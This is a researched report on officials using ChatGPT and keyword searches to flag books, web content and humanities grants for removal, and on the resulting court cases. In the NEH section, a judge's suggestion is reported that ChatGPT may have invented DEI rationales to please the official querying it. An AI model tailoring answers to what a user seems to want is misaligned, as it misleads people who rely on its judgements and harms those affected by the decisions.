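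*Using AI to Comply With Book Bans Makes Those Laws More Dangerous*, an article published by Just Security and the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, focuses on accuracy. It argues that automated tools are unsuited to the vague standards in many book bans and tend to flag too much even when the category is narrower. It gives the example of Meta's software, which removed an image of breast cancer symptoms despite a policy that allowed such images. The article treats the three wrongly flagged books as ChatGPT's errors and credits Exman with catching them. The district could partly answer the criticism about vagueness, because it had left age-appropriateness to its educators and asked ChatGPT only about sex acts.

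A broader concern in the article is that officials can use AI to escape accountability behind "a veneer of objectivity". Exman's wish for a "defensible process" fits that description uncomfortably well. But she answered reporters' questions, named the tool when Popular Science asked, and wrote in a national newspaper that the AI had been wrong.

EPIC, a digital privacy group, raised a similar concern in its *AI Harm Report* (2023). It argued that ChatGPT had given the district a list of books to ban while relieving people of the work and the accountability, and it asked whether authors and residents were supposed to "argue with a computer" if the list was wrong. In this case, Bissinger was able to argue with a person, Exman, by email, and he got his book back. But he is a famous writer whom newspapers were eager to interview, and a less prominent author might not even have heard about the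 removal.

### Asking again, and asking differently

Bissinger and an Inquirer reporter soon asked ChatGPT the question themselves about *Friday Night Lights*, and each got a no. The district had screenshots of it answering yes to what the newspaper described as the same prompt. Insider asked the district's question three times and got contradictory answers (Hagy, 2023, *The Iowa school superintendent who used ChatGPT to ban books explains why*).

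Popular Science changed the question, giving ChatGPT all 19 titles at once and asking which contained "explicit or sexual scenes". This time ChatGPT listed only four as explicit. It described six as having mature themes that were not necessarily explicit, and nine as having little or no explicit sexual content. It put *The Kite Runner* in the last group, but in a follow-up it said the novel "does contain a description of a sexual assault".

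The two answers about *The Kite Runner* contradict each other less than they seem to, because a short, restrained account of a rape could describe a sex act without being "explicit". The Iowa law's test is only whether a book describes a sex act. The book would be removed under the district's wording but would probably stay under the magazine's. Wording also matters for Jodi Picoult's *Nineteen Minutes*. Book Riot's *Districts Are Turning to AI to Ban Books* (2023) got a hedged answer that the novel might contain some sexual references, handled sensitively, and that the user should consult reviews, which a person could read as either a yes or a no. The district's question encouraged a one-word answer, as did the one-line yes-or-no prompt that officials later used on humanities grants.

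These reruns don't measure the effect of wording very well. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so an answer can change even when the question does not, as Insider found. To separate the effect of wording from chance, someone would have to ask the same model each version of the question many times and compare the share of yes answers. A district could run a smaller test in minutes. If a chatbot is asked the same question about a book ten times and answers yes six times and no four times, its answers are inconsistent, which a reviewer who asked only once would miss.

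EPIC ran its own small test on ten commonly assigned books and found errors in the other direction. ChatGPT said that *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which centres on a rape trial, did not include a sex act. It also invented an author for a real book. The answer about *To Kill a Mockingbird* may not be an error under the Iowa law, because a novel can concern an alleged rape without describing one. EPIC asked whether the book included a sex act, and people could disagree about the right answer to that question too.

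This happened in August 2023 with a chatbot far weaker than today's, so the contradictions are little evidence of how often a current model would change its answer. But even a better model can only answer the question it is given. Mason City gave ChatGPT neither the books' text nor detailed instructions. The newer models that Nakamura and colleagues tested received both the texts and detailed instructions, and still disagreed about ambiguous texts.

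In October 2026, for the American Library Association's blog, Stroshane asked ChatGPT to summarise the educational merits of books including Ellen Hopkins's *Crank*, which it had flagged in Mason City. This time it made a case for keeping the book. Both answers could be correct, since a novel can contain a sex act and also teach students something. Stroshane says the merits prompt is based on "an objective legal standard", but a neutral prompt would ask for the case on each side, or ask whether the book has educational value. The answer would make no legal difference in Iowa, where, as Hamilton put it, the state "doesn't care about the educational value of these books".

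### Trust, time or agreement

The district came close to rubber-stamping ChatGPT's answers when it announced its list. Exman's rule was to remove a book if ChatGPT answered yes, which left a reviewer nothing to decide. The checks before the announcement missed all three false flags that later reading revealed.

Some of this looks like automation bias. Exman knew *Friday Night Lights* and still accepted, at first, that it contained a sex act. But she had read it years before and for pleasure, and most people could not be sure that a book they half remember has no such passage. The staff's later conduct also suggests that they did not trust the tool strongly. They looked for evidence on all 19 titles and overrode ChatGPT on three, including one by an author who had complained loudly.

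Prior agreement is a poor explanation if it means that the administrators disliked the books. Exman and Hamilton both said they opposed the removals, and Exman's remark about protecting "kids from books" came before most of the national outcry, so it wasn't just damage control. But they did have a reason to prefer removal in doubtful cases. Wrongly keeping a book could lead to a disciplinary hearing for a teacher, and they might have expected few consequences for staff if they wrongly removed one.

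Lack of time best explains why staff first accepted all 19 flags, though the shortage was partly a decision about priorities. Exman thought the task was illegitimate and did not want to take staff away from teaching to do it properly. "Minimal time and energy" is probably the most accurate description of that first review. When staff spent more time, they rejected three of the flags, which fits this explanation. But publicity arrived in the same two weeks, and it may have made them more careful as well as more willing to find the hours.

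In January 2024 the district adopted a policy on AI tools, based on advice from the Iowa Association of School Boards. It calls for tools that are reliable "to the extent reasonable" and for staff to check that the data they use is accurate, according to Government Technology's *Mason City Schools, Iowa, Define AI Uses and Policies*.

### The law since 2023

In November 2023, publishers, authors and the state teachers' union sued over the book ban, and LGBTQ+ students and an advocacy group filed a separate suit. Federal judge Stephen Locher blocked the ban that December. The Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the block in August 2024, but it rejected the argument that removing library books is government speech and so exempt from First Amendment review, the Authors Guild reported. Locher blocked the ban again in March 2025. On April 6, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Eighth Circuit set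 that order aside too, reasoning that a school library can count as part of the curriculum. Iowa can now enforce the law while the cases continue. The challengers have asked the full court to rehear the matter, according to *PRH, Iowa Safe Schools Petition Appeals Court* (op de Beeck, 2026).

Removals have resumed on a much larger scale than Mason City's 19 titles. Jensen reports that Johnston, a suburb of Des Moines, removed more than 210 books and that at least nine districts removed George Orwell's *1984*. Jensen thinks some districts are likely using AI again but names none. The lists differ widely between districts, even though all apply the test that Exman considered more objective.

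## The US Naval Academy library and its keyword search

Staff in Mason City asked a chatbot about each title, but the US Naval Academy, which trains Navy and Marine Corps officers in Annapolis, Maryland, used a simple keyword search. In March 2025, officials searched the library catalogue, reviewed the results and rejected more than half of them. Nearly all the books they removed were back on the shelves within two months, even though the rejections suggest that people had really reviewed the results.

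### From 900 flags to 381 removals

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federally funded schools to drop teaching and programmes on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The order covered kindergarten to 12th grade, so the leaders of the Naval Academy, which is a college, thought they did not need to remove any books, according to Military.com's *Naval Academy Settles on Shorter List of Banned Books*.

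In the last week of March, a media report noted that the academy had not removed books that promoted DEI. Late that week, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office told the academy to review its library. Baldor (2025), in *U.S. Naval Academy has removed nearly 400 books from its library*, could not establish whether Hegseth or someone on his staff had given the order. The order was verbal and vague, according to CBS News' *Most books pulled from Naval Academy library returned to the shelves*, so the reviewers had no written standard to apply.

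Staff began taking books off the shelves on Monday, March 31, and finished before Hegseth arrived on Tuesday. Officials said the visit was already planned and had nothing to do with the removals.

The keyword search flagged about 900 books. The Christian Science Monitor's *In Navy library's DEI purge, books on feminism, racism, Holocaust* quotes a Navy spokesman, Commander Tim Hawkins, as saying that officials "closely examined the preliminary list" before choosing which books to remove. They chose 381. Hawkins told ABC News that the leadership of the Department of the Navy made the choice, so it did not rest with the academy's librarians.

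The library has roughly 590,000 print books, a spokesperson told The Christian Post, so the search flagged about 0.15% of them. Officials then overrode about 58% of the flags, so they were not approving every result.

The officials can't have read much, though. Even if ten of them had worked ten hours a day for four days, they would have had about 27 minutes for each of the 900 books, which is enough to read a summary and an introduction but not a history of the civil rights movement.

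The flagged books included Martin Luther King's autobiography and *Einstein on Race and Racism*, according to The College Fix's *U.S. Naval Academy removes 400 books that promote DEI from library*. Officials removed 381 books, including Maya Angelou's *I Know Why the Caged Bird Sings*, a study of Holocaust memorials and a midshipman's research thesis. Critics pointed out that two copies of *Mein Kampf* stayed on the shelves. The contrast is embarrassing, but keeping those copies wasn't a reviewing error, because nobody had asked for the removal of books by Nazis.

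On the same Monday, academy staff preparing for Hegseth's visit mistakenly removed photographs of distinguished female Jewish graduates from a display case, then later returned them. No software had flagged the photographs, so at least some of that week's mistakes came from eagerness to comply rather than trust in a tool.

### Twenty subject headings

On May 9 Timothy Dill, a senior Pentagon personnel official, sent written instructions to all the military's academies and war colleges. The Department of Defense's *Reviewing the Department's Military Educational Institution Library Collections* (2025) told the schools to identify books that might be incompatible with the department's mission and set them aside by May 21. Experts would then conduct a "deliberate review" before anyone decided what to do with the books. A temporary committee of leaders, educators and library professionals supplied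 20 search terms, including "Critical Race Theory", "Allyship" and "Gender Transition".

These terms are Library of Congress subject headings, standard labels that cataloguers assign according to what a book is about. The committee had good reason to call them more precise than keywords, because a person has already judged that the topic matters to the book. It also told librarians to search for each heading separately and to count only printed books from after 2010, reasoning that the debates behind the president's orders hardly existed in earlier literature.

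A subject heading records a book's topic, not its opinion. The memo was aimed at material "promoting divisive concepts", but the search also caught *Black Conservative Intellectuals in Modern America* and a book, praised by a conservative think tank, which argued that civil rights laws had done little to bring women and Black people into work. The memo allowed for such mistakes by saying that the search terms were only for preliminary identification and by forbidding libraries to dispose of anything before the expert review. Students still lost access to the books while the review was pending.

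By May 22 nearly all of the 381 books were back in circulation, and the academy was holding about 20 for the committee. A defence official said only two or three of them had been on the original list, according to *Navy reverses course on DEI book ban after Pentagon review* (Martinez, 2025). In July, Military.com reported that the new list had 21 books, nine of them from the original 381. Its count is probably more accurate because its reporters had seen the new list. The committee had not yet decided what to do with the books.

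### Why 381 and 21 don't give an error rate

Neither the list from the March review nor the one from the May search came from people who had read the books against a clear rule. The 372 books on which the lists differ, 98% of the 381 removed, could therefore be mistaken removals or books that the May search missed.

The criteria also changed between March, when the Navy chose its own keywords, and May, when it used the Pentagon's headings. According to BibSite's *List of Removed Books from Nimitz Library* (2025), the 381 books dated from 1977 to 2024, so the new date limit let every book from 2010 or earlier back onto the shelves without anyone having to reconsider it. Because the Navy published the list, anyone could count those books and work out how much of the drop came from the date limit alone.

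Public pressure grew over the same weeks. William Marks, a retired Navy commander, raised more than $70,000 to give midshipmen free copies of the removed books through a bookshop near the academy's gates, The 19th reported. Members of Congress and of the academy's Board of Visitors objected, and hundreds of alumni signed an open letter. The bookshop's co-owner, Jinny Amundson, believed the reaction had made the administration "much more careful this time around". She may be right, but the search terms changed at the same time, and nobody can say how many books would have returned to the shelves without the protests.

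The two lists do reveal something about the March review. One way to compare them is:

overlap = books on both lists ÷ books on either list

The two lists share nine titles, so the overlap is 9 ÷ (381 + 21 − 9), or about 2%. The lists differ so much in length that the overlap would have been only 5.5% even if all 21 books had been on the longer list.

The 12 new books are stronger evidence about the quality of the March review. They make up more than half of what the later, narrower search found, and officials carefully applying a broader standard in March should have listed nearly all of those books already. Either the keywords missed the 12 or officials saw them and let them through. Letting a few through could have been good judgement if the conservative titles were among them. Otherwise, the omissions suggest that the March review was erratic as well as too broad.

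The returns also cast doubt on how closely officials had examined the books. Search terms only determine which books a reviewer looks at. If officials had read *I Know Why the Caged Bird Sings* and concluded that its contents broke the president's orders, new search terms would have been no reason to put it back. The simpler explanation is that officials had made few findings about the books' contents and that most removals rested on a keyword and a quick look at the title, though the protests might have led the department to return books it still objected to.

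Little of this looks like automation bias. The reviewers rejected 58% of the search's output, which people who trust a tool too much don't usually do. They had a few days to carry out a vague order from the top of their own department, with a visit from the Secretary coming up, and they had much more to fear from leaving a book on the shelf than from removing one.

### Web pages, photographs and "AI tools"

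The Pentagon had already made similar mistakes online. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon DEI removal efforts marred by 'incorrectly' flagged content* reported that a memo of February 26, 2025 gave the armed services until March 5 to remove all articles, photographs and videos that promoted DEI. American Homefront Project (2025) reported that the Associated Press had counted 26,000 images that the department had flagged or removed. Pages about the baseball player Jackie Robinson's army service and the Navajo Code Talkers disappeared. Images of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, also disappeared, presumably because "gay" was one of the search words.

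At first the department denied removing any Enola Gay images and called the reports "fake news". On March 20 its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, acknowledged in a video that the department had "every now and then" wrongly taken important content offline for review "because of the realities of AI tools and other software". He also mentioned an "aggressive timeline" and said people might have removed some content maliciously.

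He therefore blamed AI for only some of the errors, and only together with other software. He did not name a tool or say how many errors AI had caused. The Department of Defense's written account of the video, *Defense Department Reassesses Archived Content*, quotes other parts of his statement but leaves out the remark about AI. It says only that "some content was archived that should not have been".

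Officials gave reporters conflicting accounts of what the software had done. Several told the Associated Press that the department relied largely on "artificial intelligence computer commands" to search for dozens of keywords, including "bias" and "female". MPR News' *The Pentagon's DEI purge* (2025) reports that the program then added "DEI" to the web address of any matching page, which led to the page's removal. An official quoted in My Central Oregon's *DOD says it 'mistakenly removed' Jackie Robinson, other content from website* also blamed the search terms for the removal of the Robinson page.

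OutKick's *Jackie Robinson Web Page Purge Due To Human Error* cites an official who said employees had flagged the pages themselves. The official said they had about a week to examine thousands of documents, with little oversight, and the software removed only what they had marked.

Both accounts could be true, since different commands interpreted the order differently. Neither supports putting most of the blame on AI. If the search flagged the pages, it matched words that people had chosen, as with the keyword list officials used on humanities grants. If employees flagged them, they used the software to carry out their own decisions. In either case, the "DEI" tag seems to have been enough to take a page down, and any careful reading came afterwards.

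The social media posts offer a rough comparison, because the automated search worked poorly there and staff went through the posts by hand. They worked nights and weekends and deleted references going back years, so people carried out a sweeping purge even where a program wasn't choosing the posts for them. Nobody has published error rates for the two methods, so the comparison can't show which was worse.

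Officials told the Associated Press that staff were often confused about the rules and removed material when in doubt, because a leader could lose their job over one leftover post. Another official, speaking to the American Homefront Project, wondered whether the people who went too far agreed with the policy or were practicing "malicious compliance", following the order so literally that their superiors would have to reverse it. Someone doing that would approve a flag because they knew it was wrong.

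Restoring content was slower than removing it. Officials were wary of putting pages back without approval from senior leaders, and they warned that most of the deleted images were permanently lost.

### Books withheld from military families' schools

The Pentagon also runs 161 schools for about 67,000 children of military families through the Department of Defense Education Activity. These schools did teach the grades the January order covered. In February 2025 the agency told staff to move books "potentially related" to the banned ideas into a collection that only staff could use.

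According to court papers in the ACLU's *Joint Appendix* (2026), staff used subject headings and keywords to find books and moved them, and specialists at headquarters reviewed them later. The agency's director swore that by March 13, 2025, staff had identified 555 titles among about 457,000 library books, or 0.1%.

Twelve students sued in April 2025. Their parents had asked for a list of the withheld books but had not received it, and the government argued in court that the list was privileged. One student in Japan could not borrow *The Handmaid's Tale*, *The Giver* or two other books, and the agency replied under oath that they were checked out and overdue. Without the list, families could not reliably tell a withheld book from an overdue one. Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles rejected the claim of privilege and published the list in July 2025, when it had grown to 596 titles, according to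 the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *E.K. v. Department of Defense Education Activity*.

In October 2025 Giles ordered the agency to return the books to the five schools the students attended and to stop removing more books there under the president's orders. She called the removal process "inconsistent", "unstructured" and "opaque", as quoted in Zick's *District Court Enjoins Books "Quarantine" at Department of Defense Schools*. In March 2026 she refused to dismiss the case, Publishers Weekly reported.

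The government has appealed against the October order. The students have appealed too, and the ACLU's *Principal Brief for Appellees/Cross-Appellants* (2026) asks the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals to extend the order to every school in the system. Military families move often, so an order limited to five schools gave the students weak protection. *DOD Book Ban Injunction Will Follow Transferring Students* (Briseño, 2026) reports that on November 5, 2026, Giles expanded the order to cover any Defense Department school that any of the students attends. The agency still does not have to return books to its other schools unless one of those students enrols there.

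## The National Endowment for the Humanities grants cancelled after ChatGPT screening

In early April 2025, the Trump administration cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. Two officials had first asked ChatGPT about many of the projects. Because a lawsuit later required the people involved to testify under oath and hand over their emails and spreadsheets, this screening is much better documented than those in Mason City and at the Naval Academy.

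The plaintiffs were the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), the American Historical Association, the Modern Language Association, the Authors Guild and seven people who had lost grants. They won on May 7, 2026, in Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). McMahon ruled without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered.

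### Two lists before ChatGPT

Before the NEH awards a grant, outside experts normally assess the application, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens advises, and the agency's chair decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that in about two decades at the agency he could recall only a couple of grants being cancelled, in cases where the recipients had broken the terms.

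In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology". NEH staff then did the first screening, rating the connection of each grant awarded since January 2021 to those subjects as high, medium, low or "N/A". Michael McDonald, who became acting chair that March, testified that the purpose was to identify grants for possible termination.

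Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh compiled the second list. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Executive Office of the President. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, both were in their twenties and had come from the technology industry, and neither had worked in government or handled grants before.

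Before he and Cavanaugh first met the NEH's leaders on March 12, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words he called "Detection Codes", including "gay", "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "melting pot". He sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", which he later admitted reflected his and Cavanaugh's "subjective" views. One of the "Craziest Grants" was for a book about prison activism over HIV and AIDS.

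On the same day, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet called "Biden Grants". It listed 1,295 awards with about $322 million unspent. Cavanaugh wrote that this money "can presumably be clawed back".

### One question, 1,162 descriptions

Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel. McMahon writes that Fox was searching the grants that NEH staff had rated "N/A". According to the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*, which indexes the released exhibits, Fox submitted the descriptions of 1,162 grants. For each, he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to respond factually in less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation.

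The words "at all" meant that a single mention of culture or identity could justify a yes. ChatGPT had no option to answer that a case was unclear, and the 120-character limit left room for only about 20 words. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Staff in Mason City had at least kept their question close to the wording of the law.

According to the American Historical Association, the prompt ended by telling ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description", an instruction that McMahon's opinion omits. Both phrases appear in answers that McMahon quotes, one of which is 178 characters long. Fox may have added the instruction partway through, after noticing the repetition, or ChatGPT may have ignored it. If he added it later, he had read enough answers to dislike their style, but he may not have checked whether they were right.

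### What ChatGPT made of the projects

One grant was for "How the City Became Plastic", a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered yes, explaining that the industry had "influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics" and adding "#DEI". The explanation summarizes the project fairly but has nothing to do with diversity.

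Another project would have used specialised imaging to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses. ChatGPT linked it to DEI because it would provide insight into "Jewish thought". A third would have digitised flap books, which have parts that readers lift, so that the flaps still worked on a screen. ChatGPT flagged it as promoting "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald said under oath that this description "mischaracterizes the grant".

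The descriptions were short summaries from the agency's spreadsheet. They did not include the full applications or the expert reviewers' assessments, so nobody could have judged a project's scholarly methods or quality from them. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox looked at the description, the size of the grant and how much money was left. Asked whether they had read the applications, he answered, "We did not". He thought the descriptions were thorough enough. They may have been thorough enough to show what a project was about, but ChatGPT could not have learned what Fox meant by DEI even from a complete application.

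McMahon's other examples include an edition of ancient Roman laws, recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra and a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibition. She chose them to show how incoherent the screening was, so they can't be used to estimate ChatGPT's error rate. She also accepted that some of the flagged projects were logically connected to themes the administration disliked.

She suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but she cites no test of it. The question set a low bar for calling a grant DEI, which could have produced many of the same answers, and ChatGPT sometimes answered no.

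ChatGPT flagged a discussion series about Chinese American veterans because it would "uplift and recognize" their contributions. It did not flag a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss literature about war, with the explanation that the programme "focuses on veterans". McMahon attributes the difference to race. She is probably right, but the descriptions also differed in other ways. A better test would change only the words "Chinese American" in the first description.

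### The acting chair's objection

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". He combined them with the staff's ratings and sent the lists to McDonald without saying how he had produced the explanations. McDonald testified that he had not known that ChatGPT was used and did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate.

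On March 31, Fox wrote to McDonald that "we're getting pressure from the top" and asked him to say if he was "no longer interested" in staying on their side. Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

McDonald replied the next day that wherever the rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". But he also wrote, "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation.

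McDonald did not know that software had written the explanations and had only a sentence or so on each grant, but still noticed that some of them were weak. Anyone who read the column carefully could therefore have easily spotted the worst errors.

However, he was not trying to stop all the cuts. He testified that the aim was to "start afresh" after the Biden administration, and he allowed DOGE to put his name on the termination notices. The president has since nominated him to be the agency's permanent chair.

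By law, McDonald was the person who could overrule a flag. He insisted under oath that he had been "the final decider", but McMahon did not believe him, because McDonald's own email contradicted this and he could not explain why some grants had survived when similar ones had not. About 40 grants survived, including those for the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. The American Historical Association's index attributes a list of recommended "grants to keep" to McDonald and Wolfson, so they may have had a little more influence over which grants survived than McMahon's account suggests.

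Fox and Cavanaugh had the power in practice but knew little about the projects. Staff who knew the projects had no say at this stage, and some did not know the cancellations were under way. Brett Bobley, the NEH's chief information officer, told one grant recipient that staff like himself "didn't realize it was happening".

Fox sent the notices from an email account outside the agency, and DOGE staff typed in McDonald's signature. On April 3, Fox reported that 1,208 of the 1,220 notices to organisations had gone out that night. The standard letter stated that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and "materially fails to comply" with its terms. It mentioned the president's agenda but not DEI or ChatGPT, so recipients could not tell from it that their grant had been given a flag they could dispute. Some had rearranged their work around the grants. Katalin Balog, a philosopher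 at Rutgers University, says she had to take leave from teaching as a condition of her $60,000 fellowship.

### Who was responsible for ChatGPT's answers?

The government argued that if grants had been classified by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it. Its lawyers wrote that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the context of the descriptions and inform the rationales. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step".

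McMahon treated ChatGPT as the government's instrument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and used the answers to justify cancelling grants. She compared blaming ChatGPT to the excuse used by the comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine Jones, "The devil made me do it". She added that lawyers who file briefs with AI-invented cases can't escape punishment by blaming the software.

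The government might have separated itself from ChatGPT's answers by showing that a person had evaluated them. But neither Fox nor the government's lawyers could name a grant that Fox had decided not to cancel after reading ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it. Fox also endorsed some of the answers under oath. ChatGPT had flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people during Reconstruction, because the event affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed that this made the documentary DEI, because "It's focused on a singular race".

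McMahon stated the rule more generally when she discussed discrimination. She wrote that AI-generated classifications are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" when the government adopts them as part of an official action. She did not have to decide what would happen if an official examined each answer and rejected the bad ones, because nobody at DOGE had done so.

The plaintiffs might never have learned about ChatGPT without the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision, with nothing in them about keyword searches or AI. In December 2025, McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which showed how the officials had chosen which grants to cancel.

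### Free speech, equal protection and authority

The free speech ruling depends on whether NEH grants pay for the government's own speech or for private expression. The government can choose its own message, and Congress can decline to pay for certain activities. But when the government funds other people's expression, it may not withdraw the money because it dislikes their views. McMahon found that NEH grants pay for private expression, because recipients own their work and it carries a standard disclaimer that the views are not the agency's.

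McMahon held that DEI is a viewpoint and that officials had cancelled grants for their supposed connection with it. Whether the connection was real made no legal difference, because the officials had acted on their belief that it was. She therefore reached the same result for a whaling museum, where the flag was absurd, and a civil rights film, where it was arguable. She also found that cancelling grants because the Biden administration had awarded them was a separate violation of the First Amendment.

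The government's best argument was that voters had elected a president with different priorities, and that an administration need not subsidise everything. Its lawyers presented the cuts as lawful moves to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). McMahon accepted that a new administration can set lawful priorities for future grants, but these grants had already been awarded. Congress had also told the NEH to support work reflecting the "diversity and richness" of American culture, so a correct "yes" from ChatGPT could be a reason to fund a project.

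The second holding concerns equal protection, the rule against government discrimination by traits such as race, religion or sex. Fox's keyword list named several groups defined by such traits. McMahon found that in hundreds of cases, ChatGPT's only stated reason was that a project involved a particular race, gender or other protected trait. When a lawyer asked Fox whether he had done anything to ensure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race, he said no. The government argued that it had not classified grants by protected traits and needed only a rational basis for its choices. McMahon thought the evidence plainly contradicted the claim about classification, and that the cancellations would fail even the easier rational-basis test.

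DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. Congress gave that authority to the NEH's chair and allowed penalties after an award only for the recipient's own failings. The president's orders told agency heads to consult DOGE but did not let DOGE decide, and the president could not have given DOGE a power that Congress had assigned to the chair.

### How much of the ruling depends on AI

Most of these findings would stand if Fox had never used ChatGPT. McMahon decided in July 2025, before she had seen any evidence about the chatbot, that the plaintiffs would probably win on free speech. She was not then persuaded that they would probably win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority. That result changed later, mainly because of emails and testimony about who had made the decisions.

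| Finding | Evidence apart from ChatGPT | What the ChatGPT records added |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE had no authority | Emails, notices and testimony about who decided | Further proof that DOGE ran the selection |
| Officials penalised a viewpoint | Staff ratings, keyword list and the government's own admissions | A written DEI reason for individual grants |
| Officials penalised a link with Biden | The "Biden Grants" spreadsheet and testimony | Little or nothing |
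| Officials discriminated by protected traits | Keywords such as "gay" and "tribal" | Hundreds of explanations based on such traits |

The cancellations would have been unlawful even if Fox had read every application carefully and correctly identified the ones that promoted DEI, because he would still have been punishing a viewpoint and had no authority over the grants. The ruling does not forbid agencies to use chatbots. An NEH chair could use one to find overdue financial reports, and then have staff check them, without raising any of these three objections.

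### The remedy and the appeals

McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful and permanently barred the government from enforcing them. The government must withdraw the termination notices and tell every affected recipient about the ruling, and it may not use the cancellations as grounds for spending the money elsewhere. The order covers the people and organisations that sued and all the recipients in the class she certified.

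It does not require the government to pay anyone immediately, so a scholar whose grant is valid again may still have to wait for the money. Recipients who want a court to order payment may have to bring a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract claims against the government.

On the day of the ruling, WTOP News reported that it was unclear whether the government would appeal. The three scholarly associations were already appealing over the closure of NEH offices and programmes. McMahon had dismissed their claims about the closures in July 2025, and the Second Circuit Court of Appeals refused that September to speed up the appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. After winning the grants case, ACLS (2026) said it was continuing this appeal and that the court would hear arguments on May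 29, 2026.

### Did the officials trust ChatGPT?

Fox testified that he used ChatGPT "to highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, and that the review was meant to put more grants on "the road to termination". He was asking for reasons to cancel them. The keyword lists and the "Biden Grants" spreadsheet, which both predate the final lists, support the same conclusion. They are better evidence than the testimony, because Fox and Cavanaugh had a lawsuit to consider by the time they explained their actions in January 2026.

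Officials who trusted ChatGPT should also have accepted its clearances, but they marked roughly 420 grants for cancellation that had no DEI label. DOGE's lists had about 1,477 grants to cancel, and McMahon counts only 1,057 that staff or ChatGPT had marked as DEI. Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they also wanted to end grants that didn't fit the administration's priorities.

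Officials ignored a "no" from ChatGPT in only some of those 420 cases. Fox submitted only 1,162 descriptions, so more than 300 of the grants on the cancellation lists can't have gone through that screening. But McDonald had specifically asked the officials to spare projects whose rationale showed no connection with DEI, and they refused.

Lack of time is a weaker explanation. The president had given agencies only 30 days from February 26 to review their grants. But if Fox and Cavanaugh had divided the 1,477 applications and spent ten minutes on each, they would have needed about 123 hours apiece, or three working weeks. They had almost that long between their first meeting at the NEH and the first notices. They could also have asked the agency's staff, who already knew the projects.

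Automation bias may have affected some individual cases. It's hard to see why anyone would want to cancel a grant for fine metalwork as DEI, and Fox may have assumed that ChatGPT had found something in the description that he had missed. A false flag could also have taken away a project's small chance of survival, since Cavanaugh agreed that a DEI grant could not go on the "keep" list. But fewer than 3% of the grants survived, so most of the oddly flagged projects would probably have lost their funding anyway.

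The officials approved ChatGPT's answers without scrutiny, mainly because the answers supported what they already wanted to do. The spreadsheet gave a written reason beside each flagged grant, which made it look as if someone had reviewed the grants individually. DOGE later announced on X that future NEH money would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes", which implied that the cancelled grants, including funding for Boston Pops recordings, did not fit that description.

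## Three Texas school districts that screened books with AI

Two new state laws pushed Texas school districts to check large numbers of books in autumn 2025, and several used AI to do it. Leander, a suburban district near Austin, screened books that teachers use in class. Pearland's trustees screened a list of books their librarians wanted to buy, and New Braunfels screened the books already in its libraries. *Texas Schools are Using AI to Screen Library Books* (Price, 2025) reports that Leander, New Braunfels and a fourth district, Katy, confirmed to Hearst Newspapers that they used AI to find titles that might break the law.

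### What Senate Bills 12 and 13 require

Senate Bill 12 prohibits diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in schools, restricts lessons on sexual orientation and lets parents exempt their children from some activities, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Leander ISD pauses dozens of books in classrooms*. The Forward's *Texas school district yanks YA Holocaust novel ‘The Devil’s Arithmetic’* quotes the law's bans on assigning "diversity, equity, and inclusion duties" to anyone and on helping students with "social transitioning", which means living as a different gender. These rules concern what staff teach and do, so districts had to work out for themselves how they applied to a novel on a reading list. Carolyn Foote, a retired librarian from the Austin area, told FOX 7 that the law does not require schools to pull classroom books in this way.

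Senate Bill 13 bans indecent and profane content in school libraries, sets up a procedure for challenges, and changes how schools buy books. The elected board must now approve new titles in an open meeting, after the public has had at least 30 days to look at the list. Extra copies of books already in the catalogue and replacements for damaged ones do not need approval. A 2023 law had required booksellers to rate books for sexual content, but a federal judge ruled it unconstitutional in October 2025, as the Dallas Observer reported.

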